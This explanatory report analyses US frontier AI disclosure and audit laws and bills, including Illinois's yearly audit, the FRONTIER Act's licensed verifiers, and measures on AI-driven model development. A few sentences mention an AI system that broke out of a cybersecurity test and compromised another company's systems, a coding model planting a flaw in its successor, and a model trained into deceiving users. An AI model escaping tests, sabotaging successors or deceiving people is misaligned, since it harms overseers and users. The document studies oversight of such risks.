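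The American measures require Larkfield to explain in its safety framework how test results affect its decisions to release a model or use it internally, but do not require it to say what result would make it stop training. Ball's draft would require a company's framework to include criteria for halting training as well as release, and to describe how the company authorises training runs.

Ball's draft would also require a "model behavior specification" describing how a company wants its model to behave, including which instructions take priority when they conflict, and how the company uses those principles in training. The requirement would apply to developers of language models designed primarily for children, and to developers that have at least 25 million monthly users and products that minors might foreseeably use. Readers could then compare the company's intentions with the model's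 behaviour.

The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on November 10, 2026, would send information about training to the government instead. Before releasing certain models, developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to them, along with information about their training, safety tests and deployment plans, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The NSA would have 30 days to review a model, with a possible extension of another 30. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release, a form of approval that the FRONTIER Act doesn't have.

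### AI systems that build the next model

The newest proposals concern recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. An AI system might write the training code, choose which experiments to run and interpret the results. If the new model is better at this work, it could speed up the next round and leave people less time to notice a mistake before it carries over into later models.

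Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act would add disclosure and audit requirements for such work, according to a Politico report described in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). She outlined her changes on November 19, but the full text was not yet out six days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). Obernolte had not signed on. Until the text appears, it is uncertain what a developer would have to disclose, how often, and whether the public would see any of it.

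In October the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published a similar framework, which would require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). Representatives George Whitesides and Pat Harrigan had introduced a similar bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, in August. It would let federal evaluators request a developer's own measurements of AI-driven development, including its estimates of how much work AI systems completed without human review and how it made those estimates. Evaluators would also have to test directly whether a model could do AI research by itself.

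The Office of Rep. George Whitesides argued in *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI* that the government cannot reliably track how fast these capabilities are growing, partly because the public does not always see companies' most advanced systems. Its example was an AI system that had broken out of a test the month before and compromised another company's systems. Because this happened during a cybersecurity evaluation, it is better evidence of poor federal visibility than of self-improvement.

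The bill is also weaker than its description might suggest. Harrigan's office said participation in federal evaluations would remain voluntary and the bill would create no new mandates, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Would Task NIST With Tracking Self-Improving AI*. A developer could therefore avoid sharing its figures by not taking part.

Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would require developers to tell the Department of Commerce within seven days if they discover evidence that a model can autonomously accelerate the development of more powerful AI systems, according to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. In the most serious cases, including evidence that a model can improve itself, the department would have to notify congressional leaders within 48 hours. The department would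 decide which models to cover based on their capabilities. Because a report depends on a particular discovery, the Act would catch a sudden jump in capability, but a company that handed a little more of its research over to AI each month might never identify a reportable moment.

Finding a good measure may be the hardest part of regular reporting. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of a proposed federal framework, lists metrics for recursive self-improvement among the tools that "do not yet exist". Suppose AI systems write 90 percent of Larkfield's code, but its engineers choose every experiment and review the results. At a rival, AI systems write only half the code but choose and launch experiments without review. Larkfield looks more automated by share of code, although the rival has handed over more control. Officials would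 need to know who makes the decisions and who checks them. Whitesides and Harrigan's request for information about work done without human review comes closer to that than a count of lines of code.

The quarterly summaries of risk from internal use could already include some of this information. If Larkfield assessed the risk that its coding model might plant a flaw in a successor, the assessment would belong in the summary. But Larkfield could leave out how much of its research is done by AI systems, in which case officials couldn't track changes from quarter to quarter.

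### Trade secrets and security

Developers object that information about training is what their competitors most want. A company may spend heavily to learn which mixture of data works best, and a rival that reads the answer saves the expense. Figures can also reveal details the developer did not disclose. For example, anyone who knows a model's number of weights and the total operations used to train it can use the formula for estimating computing power to work out roughly how much text the developer used.

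The security objection is that disclosures could help thieves and hostile governments. A detailed account of how a company protects a training run could help someone break in, and a description of how it made a model good at hacking could help someone build a similar one. Filing these documents confidentially doesn't fully solve the problem, because an agency that collects them from every leading developer becomes an attractive target itself.

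Legislators have responded with redaction, confidential filing and summaries. The state laws and the FRONTIER Act allow developers to redact their safety frameworks. Confidential filing gives the details to officials but not to the public. Under the FRONTIER Act, only officials with a specific need to know could see developers' reports on incidents and internal-use risks, and assessment reports by independent verification organizations would be exempt from public-records requests. AB 2013 and the EU template require only summaries, with so little detail that developers should have little to hide. AB 2013 has no clause on redactions, which helps explain why xAI took its objection to court.

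Ball's draft bill suggests that the objection is mainly to publishing the details. Ball opposes heavy regulation, and his bill opens with a finding that prescriptive rules on technology development are inappropriate at this stage. Yet it would require large developers to describe their controls on training runs and datasets. Sensitive material would go in a confidential annex, and developers would not have to publish trade secrets.

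Confidential filing suits safety disclosures better than copyright disclosures. An official who wants to know whether a training run has started, or whether AI systems are running experiments without review, can act on a private report. But a novelist who suspects that a company copied her books needs a public summary, and the more detail the company removes to protect its data from competitors, the less likely she is to find her publisher's website listed.

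## What the audits check

Every disclosure described so far comes from the developer. An audit brings in an outsider who can compare those disclosures with the company's internal records. How much the outsider can report depends on whether the job is a compliance audit or an adequacy assessment. Suppose Larkfield's framework had only one safeguard against biological weapons, a promise that managers would discuss the subject before each release. If the managers met every time, Larkfield could pass a compliance audit on that point even if the meetings protected nobody.

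Compliance is easier to check than adequacy because the company has already written the standard, and most of the evidence consists of dates, records and signatures. To assess adequacy, an assessor has to judge how dangerous the model is and how well the safeguards work, and experts can reasonably disagree about both. Illinois law requires a yearly compliance audit, while California and New York law do not (Latham & Watkins, 2026). The FRONTIER Act would also require compliance audits and add adequacy assessments for the very largest developers.

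### The yearly audit in Illinois

From January 1, 2028, a large frontier developer must hire an independent third party every year to audit it. A company that first qualifies after that date has 90 days to hire an auditor, so Larkfield, which starts training in January 2028, would have until about April. The act sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so the first reports may not appear until late 2028 or 2029.

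Short descriptions of the law can give the wrong idea of the audit's scope. DLA Piper (2026) calls Illinois the first state to require third-party audits of AI models, but the auditor examines the company and doesn't have to test any model. Levi and colleagues write that an outsider must audit developers' "compliance", which a reader could take to mean compliance with the whole act. The text that the Illinois General Assembly enrolled is narrower. It requires an audit of "compliance with the requirements of this Section", and the section in question, Section 10, contains these duties:

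- to publish a safety framework on the ten required topics, follow it and keep it up to date
- to publish transparency reports
- to send the state summaries of risks from internal use
- to make no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or the framework
- to justify redactions and keep the original text.

The audit doesn't cover the duties to report critical safety incidents, register with the state and protect whistleblowers, because these are in other sections. If Larkfield failed to report a fatal loss of control, the auditor wouldn't have to list the missing report as a breach. The failure could still come up indirectly, because the framework must describe how Larkfield responds to incidents. If Larkfield promises there to report them promptly, the auditor would have to check whether it kept that promise.

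Most of this is compliance work. The auditor checks that the framework explains how Larkfield sets its danger thresholds, and that Larkfield applied them, but not whether they are low enough. The ban on misleading statements can also require the auditor to judge claims about the model itself. For example, if Larkfield announced that its model could not help anyone make a biological weapon, the auditor would need to look at the test results to decide whether the announcement was misleading. The auditor has less to check under this ban when a company makes few public claims about safety.

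**Who may audit.** The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with technical experts in frontier model safety. An accounting firm that had hired such experts before could qualify. Illinois doesn't license auditors or keep a list of approved ones. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the fee depend on the result. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, and the act doesn't limit how many years in a row the same firm can do the work, so an auditor that hopes for next year's contract has a reason to avoid offending its client.

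**Access.** The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it has published under the act. To protect its secrets, the developer can restrict note-taking, forbid copying and make the auditor read documents on its premises. These limits reduce the risk of a leak but make it harder for an auditor to compare documents from different months or defend a finding the company disputes. The clause mentions materials but not staff or computer systems. An auditor could argue that the audit required interviewing Larkfield's engineers, but would have a stronger legal claim to the engineers' records.

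The auditor's report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", and describe any material deviations, the reasons for them and ways to prevent them. It must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the company has put senior people in charge and given them enough power. The report must list everyone who worked on the audit, disclose their conflicts of interest, and explain the methods and the kinds of information reviewed. The lead auditor must sign it. The words "substantially" and "material" leave room for judgement, so one auditor might treat a test that ran a week late as a material deviation while another might leave it out.

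**Publication.** Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy on its website. It must also send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the emergency management agency. These officials can request access to the report, but the developer may redact it then too. The act is weaker here than SB 1047, which would have given the Attorney General a right to the unredacted report. Illinois's act exempts unredacted copies held by officials from public-records requests, which suggests that officials may sometimes have them. It doesn't explain how they would get one, so they might have to seek it in an investigation or a lawsuit. The developer must keep the unredacted report for as long as it has a frontier model deployed, plus five years.

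### The federal compliance audit

The U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act repeats most of the Illinois clause, including the bans on financial interests and on payment tied to results, the on-site security limits and the 30 days for publication. Large frontier developers would have to hire their first auditors within a year of enactment.

The federal audit would cover less than the Illinois audit. The auditor would check the developer's conduct only against its published safety framework. The audit would not cover transparency reports or public statements unless the framework included commitments about them. If Larkfield followed its framework but published a misleading summary of its test results, an Illinois auditor would have to report the problem, but a federal auditor might not have to.

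Federal auditors would have better access, however. The bill requires the developer to give them timely access to personnel and systems as well as records. An auditor could ask an engineer when a test ran, then check the logs on the machine that ran it. The engineer's answer and the logs together are much harder to fake than a document written for the audit.

The Under Secretary of Commerce would apparently also receive the unredacted audit reports. The audit clause mentions only a redacted copy, but under the bill the Under Secretary gets the originals of redacted documents that developers must publish, and those documents include audit reports.

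Under the bill, the compliance auditor would compare the company's conduct with the company's own framework. The clause does not require the auditor to report that the framework itself falls below the federal minimum requirements. Officials would have to notice that themselves, or rely on an adequacy assessment if the company is large enough to need one.

### Judging whether the safeguards are enough

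The FRONTIER Act's adequacy assessments would apply to "very large" frontier developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months. Each would have to hire an independent verification organization (IVO), a federally licensed private body, to assess it on an ongoing basis. The IVO would examine the company's safety framework, its governance, and how it monitors and deals with risks, including those from models used only inside the company.

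The duty would begin one year after the Under Secretary licensed the first IVO able to take on the work, or 90 days after a company became large enough, whichever was later. If no organisation earned a licence, the assessments would never begin.

The IVO would judge whether the company achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. The simplest way to apply the definition is to multiply the probability of a disaster by the damage it would cause and compare the result with the expected benefits.

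Suppose a model will bring $5 billion in benefits over a year and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of contributing to a disaster that costs $500 billion. The expected loss is

$500 billion × 1/1,000 = $500 million,

so the model passes easily. If the chance were 1 in 50, the expected loss would be $10 billion and the model would fail. The outcome therefore depends on a probability that nobody can work out from past cases, because no such disaster has happened. Two honest assessors could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

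The test has another weakness, which better estimates wouldn't fix. Suppose Larkfield could buy a filter for $1 million that would cut the 1 in 1,000 risk by 90%. The filter would prevent $450 million in expected losses, so almost anyone would want Larkfield to install it. But the model already passes without the filter, and the definition doesn't require a developer to take cheap precautions once benefits exceed risks. SB 1047's duty of reasonable care would have suited this case better, because it is typically careless not to take a cheap and effective precaution.

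The definition also leaves open whose benefits count, over what period, and compared with what alternative. If a competitor already sells a similar but safer model, Larkfield's may add little benefit. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for assessments and could settle some of these points. The bill also doesn't require the IVO to multiply, so an assessor could give extra weight to very large losses on the grounds that society can't recover from some of them.

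**Reports.** The IVO would decide how often to report, but at least every six months. Each report would start a short timetable:

1. The IVO sends the report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time.
2. Within 14 days, the developer tells the IVO in writing what it has done or will do about the recommendations.
3. Within another seven days, the IVO gives the developer a signed opinion on whether those actions are enough.
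4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the Under Secretary a summary of the main findings, together with the IVO's opinion. By the same deadline it publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

Simultaneous delivery prevents the developer from withholding an unfavorable report or delaying it while arguing over the wording. However, the bill doesn't stop an IVO from showing the developer a draft, so some of that argument could happen earlier.

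The developer could impose security rules on the IVO, but only narrow ones that protect trade secrets and confidential business information. If the rules significantly limited what the IVO could see, the IVO would have to say so in its report. Officials who thought the developer had redacted too much of the public version could ask the Under Secretary to review it.

If new information showed that an earlier favourable finding was no longer valid, the IVO would have to send a supplemental report within seven days rather than wait for the next six-monthly report. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment, for example after a critical safety incident or to check whether another assessor would reach the same result. If the IVO concluded that inadequate safeguards posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours,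 so that the Secretary could consider an emergency order.

### How an IVO gets and loses its licence

An organisation that wants a licence as an assessor would submit a plan to the Under Secretary. The plan would set out its benchmarks and methods, how it would keep them up to date, how it would recommend fixes and check them, and who would do the work. The Under Secretary could grant the licence only after finding that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that every part of its plan was adequate. Expert panels could advise on the decision. The developer would still decide when to release a model.

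The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence on finding any of the following:

- The IVO's plan is materially misleading or inaccurate.
- The IVO departs from the plan in a way that seriously impairs its work.
- A change in its circumstances compromises its independence from the AI industry.
- Models it verified do not achieve acceptable mitigation of catastrophic risk.
- Advances in technology have made its methods obsolete.
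- It has failed to meet its obligations under the act.

Under an exception to the ground concerning failed models, an IVO keeps its licence if it reported the weakness and recommended adequate fixes, and the failure happened because the developer didn't carry them out. This gives an IVO a reason to report any doubts about a safeguard and to recommend a strong remedy, since a weak one wouldn't protect its licence.

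The same rule discourages favourable reports, even deserved ones. An IVO that approves a safeguard could lose its licence if the safeguard later proves inadequate, but the bill has no matching penalty for a false alarm. A cautious IVO might therefore list every weakness it can think of. Officials could then have trouble finding the few that matter, and the developer could spend months on the rest.

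Commercial pressure, however, could make an IVO more lenient, because the developer chooses the IVO and could replace one that it considered too harsh. The bill leaves the detailed rules on conflicts of interest to the Under Secretary, who could limit the developer's freedom to do this. Without such limits, an IVO would have to weigh the risk of losing its licence against the risk of losing its client. Catastrophes are rare, so a lax IVO's mistakes might go unnoticed for years, whereas an annoyed client could leave at the next renewal. The Under Secretary could also order extra assessments. If a second assessor regularly repeated some of an IVO's work, the IVO would have to expect its errors to be found even without a disaster.

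The licence is especially important because the bill largely protects IVOs from lawsuits. If a model that an IVO had assessed caused a catastrophe, victims could sue the IVO only for death or serious physical injury, and would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. A small specialist organisation might refuse the work without this protection, since a single claim could bankrupt it. But the protection also means that a merely careless IVO would face little beyond losing its licence. If there were only two or three licensed IVOs, the Under Secretary might hesitate to make a finding that required revocation, because it could leave a developer with nobody to assess it.

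### California and Virginia start with the auditors

California made two laws about auditors on September 9, 2026, but neither requires a frontier developer to hire one.

SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to decide by January 1, 2028 how an auditor can become a designated IVO. The agency must consider whether the applicant can assess the risks of an AI system, employs enough technical experts, and remains independent of the companies it assesses. An IVO may charge market rates, but its fee may not depend on the result. Each IVO must report every year to the agency and the legislature on its standards, its methods and any relevant changes in its funding. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no company has to engage an IVO to develop or deploy AI in California.

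The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, called it a "first-in-the-nation framework" for independent assessments in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. The law sets up a framework for choosing the assessors, but any assessment would be voluntary.

Earlier versions of the bill gave companies a stronger reason to volunteer. According to the bill's history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), one version would have let state-designated bodies certify models. If a certified model injured somebody, a court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. The final law omits this presumption, but a court may treat an audit performed to the agency's standards as relevant, though not conclusive, evidence in the developer's defence.

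The legislature also dropped a distinction much like the one between compliance and adequacy. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, one version would have had a state commission write both a "minimum compliance standard" and an "advanced safety standard". The advanced standard would have included criteria for judging whether a system was safe, reliable and secure. The final law contains neither standard, so each IVO will propose its own methods when it applies.

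The companion law, AB 1405, is stricter because it applies to auditors whether or not they want a special designation. From January 1, 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered AI audit without registering with the state. A covered audit is one that examines the controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. If a developer voluntarily hired someone to check its compliance with SB 53, that person would probably have to register. An audit done only to comply with Illinois law might not be covered, but since the two states require such similar frameworks, an auditor might want to check compliance with both states' laws in one audit.

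Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an auditor must tell the client what it found, how to fix each deficiency where appropriate, and whether the company followed its internal safety standards. The auditor must also describe gaps in its evidence or access. These requirements suit a compliance audit, and the law doesn't tell the auditor to judge whether the company's safety standards were good enough.

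AB 1405 has more detailed independence rules than the Illinois act. An auditor may not evaluate its own work, so a firm that designed Larkfield's safety tests couldn't later audit them. It may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, was an employee of the client with material responsibility for the subject of the audit. Its staff may not seek or accept a job with the client during the audit. An earlier version would have extended that ban for 12 months afterward, but the final law lets staff join the client as soon as the audit ends. Someone who hopes for such a job has a reason to be lenient, even if they don't discuss it with the client during the audit.

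Registration is also less demanding than the licence in the FRONTIER Act. An auditor files its contact details, certifications and operating procedure, and pays a fee. The state law requires competent staff, but it doesn't require a finding that every part of an applicant's plan is adequate, as the FRONTIER Act does. The state can investigate complaints and remove an auditor from the register. Licensed accountants can satisfy many of the requirements by following their profession's rules.

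Virginia has only commissioned a study of IVOs. As introduced, SB 384 would have let organisations apply to a state agency for an IVO licence, according to Virginia Public Access Project's *SB384* (2026). The enacted version, Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 426*, directs the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to evaluate the feasibility and effects of a system of IVOs. The commission must also examine existing safety requirements, ways of measuring whether they work, practices in other states and the cost to the budget. Its report was due by November 1, 2026 (Williams Mullen, 2026). Fathom (2026), which supports IVOs, reported in a press release that the measure passed by 84 to 14 in one chamber and 40 to 0 in the other. Those votes show broad support for studying the idea, but legislators might vote differently on a bill that required assessments.

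### How much confidence an audit can give

Two audits can address the same question and still deserve very different amounts of trust. An auditor who reads a company's summary of a test knows less than one who reads the raw results, and less again than one who repeats the test. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make such differences clear:

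- **AAL-1** is an audit of limited duration that focuses on a particular system and relies heavily on information from the company. It represents the best of current practice, and the paper recommends it as a baseline for frontier AI generally.
- **AAL-2** involves more non-public information, less reliance on the company's word, and a broader look at risks across the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
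- **AAL-3** requires the auditor to take still less for granted and examine more of the company's systems and processes. It is not yet feasible.
- **AAL-4** is continuous verification that can rule out significant deception by the company. It is not yet feasible either.

The levels measure how far a reader can trust an audit's conclusion, whichever question the audit answers. An auditor could establish beyond serious doubt that Larkfield had followed a poor framework. An IVO could also give a favourable opinion on Larkfield's safeguards after relying too much on the company's own data.

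Neither the Illinois act nor the FRONTIER Act mentions these levels. Their clauses on scope and access still allow a rough comparison.

| Audit | Features of a higher level | Features of a lower level | Nearest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois yearly audit | Unredacted documents; company-wide controls | Access clause names only materials; no monitoring between audits | Between AAL-1 and AAL-2 |
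| FRONTIER Act compliance audit | Also access to staff and systems | No monitoring between audits | AAL-2, if the auditor uses its full access |
| FRONTIER Act IVO assessment | Ongoing monitoring; the IVO's own methods; updates when findings expire | No duty to rule out deception | AAL-2, with some features of higher levels |

The placements describe what the texts permit, and actual audits could differ. A federal compliance auditor who reviewed only documents would fall well short of AAL-2, and an Illinois auditor who persuaded a company to give access to its systems could reach it.

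The IVO assessment comes closest to what Brundage and colleagues recommend. They argue that a company's software and models change so quickly that an audit's conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. They therefore want auditors to state the conditions under which a finding holds and withdraw it when those conditions change. The supplemental reports in the FRONTIER Act would work roughly this way. In Illinois, a developer could release a much more capable model the day after its audit ended, and the published report would stay on its website until the next one replaced it.

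All the legal audits also cover less than the paper proposes. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to check for ordinary product failures, theft of users' data, and social harms such as addiction to AI, as well as misuse of models. The Illinois act and the FRONTIER Act focus on catastrophic risk. A chatbot that encouraged several users to harm themselves could therefore be a serious problem for its developer without affecting the developer's audit.

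### A late test and a high threshold

Larkfield's first model shows how the audits would differ in practice. Suppose Larkfield's framework promises a biology test before engineers use any new model extensively. In the test, volunteers with no training in biology plan a laboratory procedure with the model's help. If they score 80 percent or more, Larkfield must add safeguards and restrict access to the model.

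Larkfield's engineers start using the model widely on June 1, 2028, but the test doesn't happen until June 22. Volunteers score 20 percent without the model and 60 percent with it. Because 60 percent is below the threshold, Larkfield adds no safeguards. Most outside biologists would have set the threshold at 40 percent, since a beginner who scores that high could already be dangerous.

The Illinois auditor would compare the two dates and find that the test was three weeks late. If she considered the delay material, she would describe it in her report and include Larkfield's explanation, which might be that the contractor running the test was short of staff. She might recommend that the company's systems block wide access to a model until someone records a test result. She would also look at the internal controls and might find that the safety manager knew about the delay but had no authority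 to stop the engineers. If Larkfield had told the state in a quarterly summary that the test came before internal use, she would have to consider whether the statement was misleading.

The auditor would have much less to report about the threshold. Larkfield had to describe how it sets thresholds, and it did. It said it would act at a score of 80 percent, and the score was 60 percent. She could properly conclude that Larkfield had substantially complied with the law apart from one late test. Members of the public who read that might think an expert had approved the threshold, when none had considered it.

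A compliance auditor under the FRONTIER Act would reach much the same result. If Larkfield's documents gave the wrong dates, he would be more likely to discover the true ones, because he could question the engineers and inspect the system logs. But he would apply Larkfield's threshold as written.

Suppose that Larkfield were large enough to need an IVO. The IVO would also report the late test, because its findings must cover whether the company followed its framework. Since it monitors the company continuously, it might learn of the delay in June, while the Illinois auditor might find it many months later. The IVO would also examine the threshold. It could ask why Larkfield chose 80 percent, compare that choice with the biologists' view, and recommend 40 percent with safeguards to match. Larkfield would have 14 days to respond. If the IVO believed that the model posed an imminent catastrophic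 risk as things stood, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce.

Even so, the bill wouldn't automatically treat the high threshold as a failure. The IVO would have to decide whether the threshold left the model's catastrophic risk greater than its benefits. If the model saved Larkfield's engineers a great deal of work and only a few hundred trusted employees could use it, the IVO might conclude that the benefits were greater. Larkfield's safeguards would then be acceptable under the bill's definition, though the IVO could still criticise the threshold in its report.

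## The case for disclosure and audits, and no more

The Illinois auditor in the last example reported Larkfield's late test and left its 80 percent threshold alone. Supporters of disclosure and audits think the law should go about that far for now. They want a large developer to publish its safety framework, report serious incidents and, in most versions, let an outsider check that it keeps its word. They don't want officials to set the threshold or hold a general veto over releases. Their argument has five premises:

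1. Developers know much more about their models than regulators do.
2. Methods of testing for danger change too fast to write into a statute.
3. The severe risks come from a few very large companies, so the law can leave everyone else alone.
4. Once a company publishes a promise, outsiders can check it and the state can punish a breach.
5. The growing record of reports and incidents will show lawmakers whether they need to do more.

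Anyone who accepts all five has good reason to require disclosure now and wait before requiring anything stricter.

### What regulators don't know

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Dario Amodei explains why Anthropic, the AI company he runs, supported transparency laws. In 2023 and 2024 the company thought AI might one day help someone make a biological weapon, but it didn't know what form the danger would take or how best to test for it. A detailed law written that early might have created pointless work and missed the main danger. Amodei cites the economist Friedrich Hayek's point that regulators often lack the information they need to weigh complicated trade-offs, and the Collingridge dilemma, which is that people struggle to foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily.

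A threshold based on training can miss capable models. In September 2024, while SB 1047, which used such a threshold, was on Newsom's desk, OpenAI released o1, a model that improves its answers by spending longer on them. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, though it almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) argued that rigid government standards would be counterproductive because evaluation methods go out of date within months.

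But this is an argument for flexible rules, which don't have to leave every choice to the developer. An agency could update the tests, or licensed verifiers could choose them, as under the FRONTIER Act. Regulators also know some things that developers don't. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a blueprint for a federal law published in June 2026, points out that the government has classified intelligence and expertise in weapons defence that no private company can match. And if nobody can yet measure danger reliably, neither can Larkfield, which is a reason to trust its 80 percent threshold less.

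### Regulating companies rather than models

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that rules for the most advanced AI should apply to the companies that develop it, rather than to models with certain properties or to particular uses. SB 1047 would have regulated AI based on a model's properties, and HB 1709, a Texas bill of 2025, would have regulated it based on how people used it.

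Those who favor disclosure and audits but nothing further doubt that legislators can define a model's training compute well enough. Legislators would have to decide whether to count the computing power a developer uses when one model writes training text for another, and the work lost when a training run crashes and restarts. They would also have to decide whether the law covers a new model built with a more efficient design that a regulated model discovered. States could decide differently, and companies could plan their training to stay just below the threshold. A law that applied only once a company found a dangerous capability would be worse, because it would reward companies for not looking.

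Some risks also don't come from any single model. Suppose a company has a highly capable AI agent with no dangerous knowledge of biology, and a much weaker model that has such knowledge. The two could be alarming together even if neither seems so alone. A company might also fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems. Rules about the properties of models would not address either problem.

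Regulating uses of AI can burden far more people than regulating its largest developers. HB 1709 would have required businesses to write risk plans and impact assessments when AI affected decisions about jobs, loans or other services. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a company might have needed these documents just to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm helps decide who sees the advertisement. Users are also poorly equipped to deal with some of the worst risks. If a model learned during training to deceive people, its customers would probably have no way to tell.

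The alternative resembles bank regulation. Regulators can examine drugs individually because a drug doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, but they supervise banks as companies because a failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product risky overnight. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks, because a widely used model needs constant protection against new attacks. They suggest, for example, covering any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research in the previous year or plans to in the current one. A company might try to split its spending among subsidiaries, but banking law already has ways to treat companies under common control as one. Such a split would also be easy to notice because there are so few companies at the frontier.

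The American laws combine a computing threshold for models with a size test for companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan say a mixed design could be a sensible intermediate step.

Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, supports the FRONTIER Act but found a gap in its size test. A company has to hire an IVO only if it exceeds both the revenue and spending thresholds, so a laboratory that spent $15 billion before selling anything would be exempt. King would apply the requirement to any company that exceeds either threshold. The state laws have a similar gap, since a company with little revenue avoids their heavier duties however much it spends.

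The case for regulating companies doesn't settle how strict the rules should be. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe options ranging from disclosure to the constant inspections that nuclear plants face, without choosing among them. They also admit that their approach could become inadequate if dangerous capabilities spread, and that they have no very good answer to that problem. In 2025 they counted five to ten American companies at the frontier. If cheaper models from hundreds of other developers could help someone make a biological weapon, rules for those few companies would miss much of the danger.

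### The comparison with securities law

Policing published promises has a precedent in finance. After the stock market crash of 1929, Congress created the Securities and Exchange Commission and required listed companies to disclose important risks. A company with a reckless business plan can sell shares if it describes the plan honestly, because investors, not the commission, decide whether the shares are a good investment. Tech Policy Press' *AI Isn't a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure* argues that such disclosures turn private knowledge into facts the public can verify, which helps auditors, banks and journalists. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) also uses financial disclosure as a model for AI.

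Disclosure laws treat Larkfield's threshold much as the commission treats a business plan. Anthropic's 2025 proposal would have made it illegal for a company to lie about whether it followed its framework, so that existing whistleblower protections would cover an employee who exposed the lie. It would also have stopped companies from withdrawing their voluntary disclosures.

The comparison fails when a model harms someone who never chose to deal with the company. An investor who dislikes Larkfield's risks can buy other shares, but a patient has no such choice when someone uses Larkfield's model to attack their hospital.

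Suppose Larkfield's shares are worth $20 billion, and its model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $500 billion in damage. Shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth, so their expected loss is

$20 billion × 1/1,000 = $20 million.

The expected damage to society is $500 million, of which investors would bear only $20 million, or 4 percent. Better disclosure would help them estimate their share more accurately, but even perfectly informed investors would have little financial reason to demand safeguards against the rest.

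Stanford Law School's *California’s Disclosure Gambit* (2026) objects more broadly that financial disclosure didn't prevent the 2008 crash, and that disclosure works only alongside enforcement and performance standards. Defenders can reply that courts and government should protect people whom the market doesn't. Ball's draft statute relies partly on tort law, which lets injured people sue those who carelessly harmed them, and favours it over fixed rules or licences. The draft would also let the Federal Trade Commission penalise a company that broke its disclosure rules. A published framework could help a victim prove that the company knew about a risk and ignored it. But the lawsuit would come after the disaster, and a $500 billion judgment would bankrupt Larkfield long before it had paid all its victims.

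### Whether the record leads to action

If neither investors nor courts can prevent the worst harms, much depends on lawmakers using the record to decide when stricter rules are needed. Anthropic gave this as a reason for its 2025 proposal. Amodei explains that lawmakers could use the evidence to write precise laws against the most serious risks once the risks became clearer.

This premise is the first to fail, because it requires the evidence to appear before a disaster and lawmakers to act on it in time. The evidence did appear for cyberattacks, at least, when Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. In June 2026 Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary published alongside Amodei's essay, concluded that "transparency alone is no longer sufficient." But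 Amodei worried that even the early policy responses were at least a year behind the technology, and noted that Congress can take several years to act. The disclosure laws don't require anyone to act on what developers disclose.

Earlier warnings would help. Under Ball's draft, critical safety incidents include the first time a model reaches a dangerous capability threshold in the company's framework, even if nobody is hurt. The state laws have no such category. However, the draft lets each company decide in its framework how to report incidents to outsiders, so officials might not get the warning quickly.

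### Where supporters would stop

Supporters of disclosure disagree about how much checking to add to it, and some have moved towards stricter rules.

| Proposal | Companies with the main duties | Required outside check | Who decides on release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2025 | For example, about $100 million in revenue, or $1 billion a year in research or capital spending | None | Developer |
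| Ball's draft, 2025 | At least $1 billion in AI research spending over 36 months | None | Developer |
| OpenAI, June 2026 | Large frontier developers; no figure given | Yearly compliance audit, periodic technical assessments and a federal test before release | Developer |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months | Yearly compliance audit; adequacy assessments for the very largest | Developer, except in an emergency |
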